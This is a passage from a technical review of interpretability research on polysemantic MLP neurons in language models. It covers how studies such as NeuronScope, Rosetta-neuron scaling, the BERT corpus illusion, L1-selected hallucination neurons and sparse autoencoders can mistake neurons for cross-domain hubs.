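Another check is to collect the texts that activate a neuron most and see whether they have one theme or several. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) automates this with several language-model agents. The first agent lists every plausible explanation for a neuron's top texts, which come from chats and web pages. Others break these explanations into single conditions and group the similar ones. The last agent revises each group's description several times, based on how well it predicts the neuron's activation.

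The method found an average of 4.5 to 5.5 meanings per neuron in the layers tested in Llama 3.1 8B, and 2.2 to 2.5 in Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B. The average correlation between the neurons' actual activations and those predicted from descriptions of these meanings was between 0.39 and 0.66, depending on the model and layer, so the descriptions leave much of the neurons' behaviour unexplained.

If these counts are roughly right, a neuron that passes a threshold in two domains may well have a separate meaning in each. But the counts depend on how the agents group descriptions. They might assign three meanings to the neuron for quantities, one each for recipes, physics problems and company accounts. For the prescription neuron, an explanation such as "a medicine under a legal rule" contains two conditions, and an agent that separates them would wrongly count two unrelated meanings for a neuron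 that integrates two domains.

It is also unclear what counts as unrelated. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines a concept as a reusable unit of information that need not match any human category. A neuron could therefore be responding to a single unnamed concept even if the texts that activate it most look like a random mixture to a person, or to a language model trained on human writing.

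Some researchers separate a neuron's meanings by activation strength. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) reports that most of a handful of polysemantic neurons in GPT-2 had fairly distinct activation levels for different classes of text, although in one example the levels overlapped completely. *Polysemy of Synthetic Neurons* (2025) instead reports that a neuron's meanings overlap across activation levels, but that the texts become more uniform at the highest levels. Counting only activations above a high threshold could therefore make a polysemantic neuron look like a specialist. Activation levels would not separate the meanings of neuron A, which activates equally strongly for enzymes and tenancies.

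These methods all depend on the texts researchers feed to the model. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) uses only the weights. It compares a neuron's weights with every token in the model's vocabulary and observes that neurons which promote one coherent concept have high kurtosis, meaning a few tokens stand out far above the rest. Its method, ROTATE, searches for rotations of the weight vector that maximise kurtosis, and each result is a "vocabulary channel" with its own set of tokens. The paper reports that these channels match the neuron's behaviour better than descriptions based on sparse autoencoders. But a list of channels doesn't show whether the neuron adds them or requires them together, and it may omit functions with no characteristic tokens, such as keeping activations at a usable scale.

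### How far polysemanticity undermines single neurons

Circuits made of polysemantic neurons can still be small. Arora and colleagues needed roughly 200 neurons for the choice between singular and plural verbs. They needed about as many features when they used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that rewrite a model's activations as a longer list of mostly inactive features. Earlier comparisons had used the outputs of the MLP block, which mix the contributions of all its neurons, and circuits built from those outputs had to be about 100 times larger.

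Arora and colleagues also traced how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct finds the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Their method selected 257 neurons. They picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". When they suppressed the Texas group, the model named the capital of another state. They then varied a single "say a capital" neuron on 50 questions about different states, and for most questions they could change the model's top answer from the capital to the state.

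So a single neuron can have a consistent role, and polysemanticity isn't a reason to dismiss every neuron that responds broadly. But some of the 23 neurons respond to unexpected things. One neuron in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group responds to words that end in "un". The questions are also all about American geography, so the experiment can't show whether a neuron combines distant subjects.

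Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, asked which neurons are likely to have one meaning. They ran the same 10 million tokens through pairs of independently trained models and matched neurons whose activations were each other's closest match, which they call Rosetta neurons. In models with about 100 million to 30 billion parameters, the number of Rosetta neurons grew roughly as the total number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. With a power of 0.6, a model with 50 times as many neurons would have about 10 times as many Rosetta neurons, so their share of all neurons would be about a fifth as large.

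Their explanation treats neurons as a limited budget. Let w_r be the importance of the feature ranked r, which falls as r^(−β) with β above 1, and let s_r measure how cleanly one neuron isolates that feature. With N neurons, the model solves

maximise Σ w_r × log(1 + s_r), subject to Σ s_r ≤ κN

where κ is a constant. The logarithm means that cleaning up a feature brings less and less benefit, so the best solution isolates the most important features and leaves the rest in superposition. The number of isolated features grows as N^(1/β), which gives a power of 0.6 when β is 5/3.

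The theory predicts that Rosetta neurons become more selective as models grow, while other neurons stay mixed. To test this, Dravid and colleagues compared each neuron's output vector with the vocabulary and calculated the kurtosis, much as ROTATE does. In the Pythia models, average kurtosis rose with model size for Rosetta neurons and stayed near zero for the others. Rosetta neurons in larger models also responded more to code and mathematics, relative to how common these were in the text. One of them identified JavaScript functions in a collection of several programming languages with an F1 score of 0.98, where 1 is perfect. Another neuron fired on JavaScript but had no counterpart in the other model. It scored 0.09, barely above the 0.06 for random selection, because it also responded to similar web code.

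If this holds generally, the number of possible false hubs grows faster than the number of selective neurons. Recurrence across models would then be a useful but imperfect check. Two models are unlikely to make the same accidental pairing of enzymes with tenancies, but neurons for punctuation probably recur too. Low kurtosis shows only that a neuron has no clear set of output tokens, so a neuron that combines medicine with law and passes the result to a later layer might also have low kurtosis. Dravid and colleagues describe their measures of selectivity as proxies for trends in whole populations.

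### Shared words and formats

A neuron with one meaning can also be a false hub if it responds to something found in texts from every domain, such as question templates or function words like "the" and "of". A neuron might have an activation of 2 on multiple-choice questions in both medicine and law, but 0.1 on ordinary prose in either subject. A study that used only exam questions would count it as a generalist. In mixture-of-experts models, changing the format changed most of the top neurons for a subject. Han and colleagues found that similar meanings explained part of the overlap between tasks.

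Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, report a result that may have the same cause. They trained each classifier on one domain to predict from a model's neurons whether the model's answer was wrong, then tested it on five other domains. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen wrong answer higher than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is chance. Transfer was usually poor, but classifiers trained on law averaged 0.698 on science, and those trained on science averaged 0.722 on law. In Mistral 7B, the two figures were 0.873 and 0.845.

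Vaddi and Vaddi suggest that legal and science questions both need structured logical reasoning. However, these were also the only two multiple-choice sets, so the classifiers might have used neurons that track uncertainty between lettered options, whatever the subject. A shared format did not guarantee transfer, since moral judgement and code vulnerability both had two possible answers and barely predicted each other (0.530 and 0.508). But the code classifiers reached only 0.585 even on code, so there was little to transfer.

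The best control is to vary subject and format independently, for example by asking the same legal and scientific questions with and without answer options. If transfer between subjects occurs only within a format, the neurons probably track the format. However, choosing an option and recalling an answer may be different operations, and a neuron could fail to transfer between formats for that reason.

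Removing the tokens that domains share has a similar problem. Words like "unless" and "if" appear in every domain, but in a sentence about who may sell codeine they connect the medicine to the rule. A neuron that combines the two might respond at exactly the tokens this control removes.

### The choice of corpus

A neuron can appear to change its meaning when researchers test it on different texts. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this in an early language model. In questions from Quora, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, they described historical events and began with a date, and in novels they mentioned people handling documents, a business card and a walkie-talkie. Someone who saw only the Quora sentences would conclude that the neuron responds specifically to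 song titles, but seeing all three sets together could lead them to mistake it for a cross-domain hub.

For each of 25 randomly chosen neurons, Bolukbasi and colleagues showed annotators the ten sentences that most activated it, mixed in with random sets of sentences, without saying which were which. The annotators agreed on a pattern in 80% of the top-ten sets and 14% of the random sets. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across four corpora. But annotators also agreed on a pattern in 82% of cases when the researchers ranked sentences along random directions in the model's vector space, so a convincing theme among a neuron's top sentences is no evidence that the neuron itself is special.

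A neuron can appear to span domains partly because each corpus occupies its own region of the vector space, with similar sentences close together. The top ten sentences in any direction come from the edge of a region, where neighbouring sentences resemble each other. These sentences need not activate the neuron strongly in absolute terms. For the same neuron in two corpora, the ranges of the top ten activations overlapped only 38% of the time.

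Some patterns did hold across corpora. Bolukbasi and colleagues checked whether particular words became steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's activation rose. They found such a trend for 27.0% of neuron-word pairs in novels and 22.7% in the Wikipedia passages. The trend went in the same direction in both corpora for 5.9% of pairs, compared with about 3% if trends in the two corpora were unrelated.

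Researchers can guard against the illusion by pooling several corpora, comparing activations on the same scale and including random directions as a control. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) drew its texts from the Pile, a collection of many datasets, and studied neurons that predict one specific next token. The top texts for each neuron and its associated attention head came from at least two of these datasets, which makes it less likely that the apparent role was specific to one corpus. Such a neuron spans domains because the same word appears in them. The check covers only the strongest activations, so it would miss a different role at lower levels.

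The original finding may apply less strongly to MLP neurons. Bolukbasi and colleagues studied single numbers in BERT's final sentence vectors, where there may be little reason for a feature to line up with one number. Each MLP neuron separately applies a nonlinear function to the weighted sum of its inputs, and Arora and colleagues think this encourages features to line up with neurons.

### Unstable selection

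The classifiers of Vaddi and Vaddi build on a claim that Gao and colleagues made in 2025. They reported that fewer than 0.1% of MLP neurons are enough to predict whether a model will hallucinate, which means stating something false as if it were true. The method gives a classifier the contribution of every neuron and penalises the weights it uses:

cost = prediction error + λ × Σ |weight|

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. This L1 penalty pushes most weights to exactly zero, and the neurons that keep a weight are the "hallucination neurons".

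The classifier's choice of neurons becomes arbitrary when their activations rise and fall together. Suppose neurons P and Q have identical activations and the classifier needs a total weight of 1 from them. The penalty is λ whether P gets all the weight, Q gets all of it or they share it equally, so a small change in the data can determine which one researchers report. If the penalty used squared weights (an L2 penalty), giving all the weight to one neuron would incur a penalty of λ and sharing it equally would incur λ/2, so the classifier would keep both.

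Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) checked for this problem in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*. They tested Gemma 3 4B, which has 348,160 MLP neurons, on general trivia (TriviaQA), biomedical questions (BioASQ) and web search questions (NQ-Open).

| Dataset | Neurons selected | Correlated above 0.7 with an unselected neuron | Jaccard overlap between resamples | Share also selected with an L2 penalty |
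|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 10 | 7 | 0.47 | 10% |
| BioASQ | 8 | 8 | 0.69 | 25% |
| NQ-Open | 4 | 4 | 0.45 | 0% |

Nineteen of the 22 selected neurons had a close substitute that the classifier left out. No neuron appeared in all three sets. The trivia and biomedical sets shared four neurons, the trivia and web sets shared one, and the biomedical and web sets shared none.

The biomedical and web questions had something in common, even though the neuron sets selected for them were disjoint. The classifier trained on web questions scored 0.809 on biomedical ones, and the one trained on biomedical questions scored 0.646 on web ones. Unstable selection could explain the disjoint sets. Neurons P and Q may have carried the same signal in both datasets, with P selected for one dataset and Q for the other.

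The penalty on weights can also make a neuron appear shared when it only carries separate features for each domain. Suppose neuron R carries two unrelated features, one that accompanies errors in medicine and another that accompanies errors in law. If R's activations are ten times as large as those of other neurons, it needs only a tenth of the weight to have the same effect. Unless researchers first put all activations on a common scale, the penalty therefore favours R in both domains. R would appear in both sets of selected neurons, while neurons that carry only one of the features would appear in neither.

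Resampling gives a fairer standard for overlap than 1. The trivia and biomedical sets had a Jaccard overlap of 0.286, but their overlaps with resampled versions of themselves were only 0.47 and 0.69. Researchers could also group correlated neurons and compare the groups between domains. This would recover the link between P and Q, but could also merge neurons that are correlated in one set of texts and do different jobs elsewhere.

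Vaddi and Vaddi infer that different domains involve different populations of neurons, because their classifiers performed worse across domains than within them. In five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, the average AUROC was 0.783 within a domain and 0.563 across domains. But they did not report how much the sets of neurons overlapped between domains. Even when they retrained a classifier on the same domain with a new random seed, the average Jaccard overlap was only 0.467.

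Some failed transfers even suggest that domains share neurons. In Nemotron 4B, the classifier trained on code scored 0.210 on moral judgements, far below chance. Reversing its predictions would give 0.790, so its neurons carried information about moral errors. Vaddi and Vaddi interpret this as interference between mechanisms, but there is a simpler possible explanation. A neuron might make the model more likely to answer "yes" in both domains. If most of the model's "yes" answers are wrong on code but right on moral questions, that neuron would predict errors on code and correct answers on moral questions, even though it has the same effect in both.

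A classifier that scores below chance on another domain lowers the average transfer score, even though it may separate that domain's examples well once its predictions are reversed. Nemotron's five classifiers from other domains averaged 0.578 on moral judgements, but reversing the two that scored below chance raises the average to 0.716. That figure is somewhat too high because the reversals were chosen after seeing the results, on a test of only 66 questions. Still, a low average transfer score is weak evidence that domains use separate neurons.

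Even a neuron that passes these checks may have little effect on the answer. Vaddi and Vaddi set their selected neurons to zero and saw no significant change in the error rate. Cavus and colleagues found a small effect on trivia, where accuracy fell from 49.6% to 47.2%, compared with a fall to 48.2% for random neurons from the same layers. They also identified a neuron in layer 16 that appeared in the trivia and biomedical sets for Gemma and in the biomedical set for MedGemma, a related medical model. This neuron is a reasonable candidate for a generalist, but they have not tested it on its own.

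### Integration spread over many neurons

A search for single hubs can fail because the model combines domains across many neurons. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) cites a small network that had learned a hierarchical equality task. The task is to decide whether two pairs have the same relation, meaning that the items are equal in both pairs or unequal in both. The network carried out the expected steps exactly, but only in representations distributed across neurons. A search for a single neuron that represented "the first pair is equal" would have missed this computation.

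The effect in each neuron may also be too small to detect. Suppose 400 neurons each have an interaction of 0.1 between medicine and law, and the measurement varies between sets of four texts with a standard deviation of 1. With 100 sets, the standard error for one neuron is 0.1, so its interaction can't be distinguished from zero. If the variation is independent between neurons, the average over all 400 has a standard error of 0.005, and the interaction is 20 times that size. In a real model some interactions would be positive and others negative, so researchers would have to learn how to weight the neurons using some texts and test the weighting on others.

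The budget model of Dravid and colleagues gives a reason to expect this. Texts that combine a medicine with a legal rule are rarer than texts about either subject. If rarity makes the combination less important for prediction, it would be among the last features to get its own neuron.

Nordfors offers a possible but weakly supported example of distributed sharing. For patterns such as the tipping point, he chose large sets of neurons that together carry about half of the pattern's weight in each layer, and neurons outside the set carry the rest. Most neurons in a set also serve other patterns and topics, so averaging their labels would reveal very little about the pattern.

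The usual remedy is to look for a direction, a weighted combination of many neurons, and change the activations along it. This creates a new risk of false positives. Makelov and colleagues argued in 2023 that such a change can alter the output by a route the model does not normally use. *A Reply to Makelov et al.* objects that even intuitive explanations can count as illusions under their definition, and that distributed structure is a fact about how networks work. Both positions leave researchers free to search for directions, as long as they test the result on new texts and check that activation along the direction varies naturally with the information it is supposed to carry.

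### What sparse autoencoders can settle

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are the most common tool for finding such directions. An SAE approximates a vector of activations x as

x ≈ f₁ × d₁ + f₂ × d₂ + f₃ × d₃ + …

where each d is a fixed direction and each f is the activation of one feature. Training rewards an accurate approximation and penalises active features, so only a few are active at a time.

An SAE can give good evidence that a neuron is polysemantic. If neuron A contributes to one feature for enzymes and another for tenancies, and the model's behaviour changes separately when researchers alter each feature, the two-domain response probably comes from superposition. An SAE can also reveal a pattern spread across many neurons that no single neuron represents.

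A feature that is active in two domains needs the same tests as a neuron. It could respond to punctuation or question format, or it could add two inputs without combining them. The sparsity penalty used to train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can even create an apparent combination. Suppose the model represents medicine as (1, 0) and law as (0, 1), so a text about both gives (1, 1). Two separate features reproduce this with a total activation of 2, while a single feature in the direction (0.71, 0.71) reproduces it with 1.41. If the penalty depends on total activation and such texts are common enough, the SAE may learn a "medicine and law" feature even though the model represents the two separately.

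SAEs can also hide sharing between domains. Arora and colleagues mention splitting and absorption as known problems. In splitting, an SAE divides one feature into several narrower ones. A feature for tipping points might become one for ecology and another for politics, so a shared pattern would look like two domain-specific ones. In absorption, a specific feature takes over part of a general one. A feature for medicines might not activate on "codeine" because a separate codeine feature already covers it. Every SAE also leaves an error, the part of x that its features fail to reproduce, and the combination of two domains could be in that error.

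An SAE describes the contents of a vector, so it does not show which neuron produced them or how. Its features can still help with the interaction test on a neuron's input by supplying the directions for medicine and law that the test requires.
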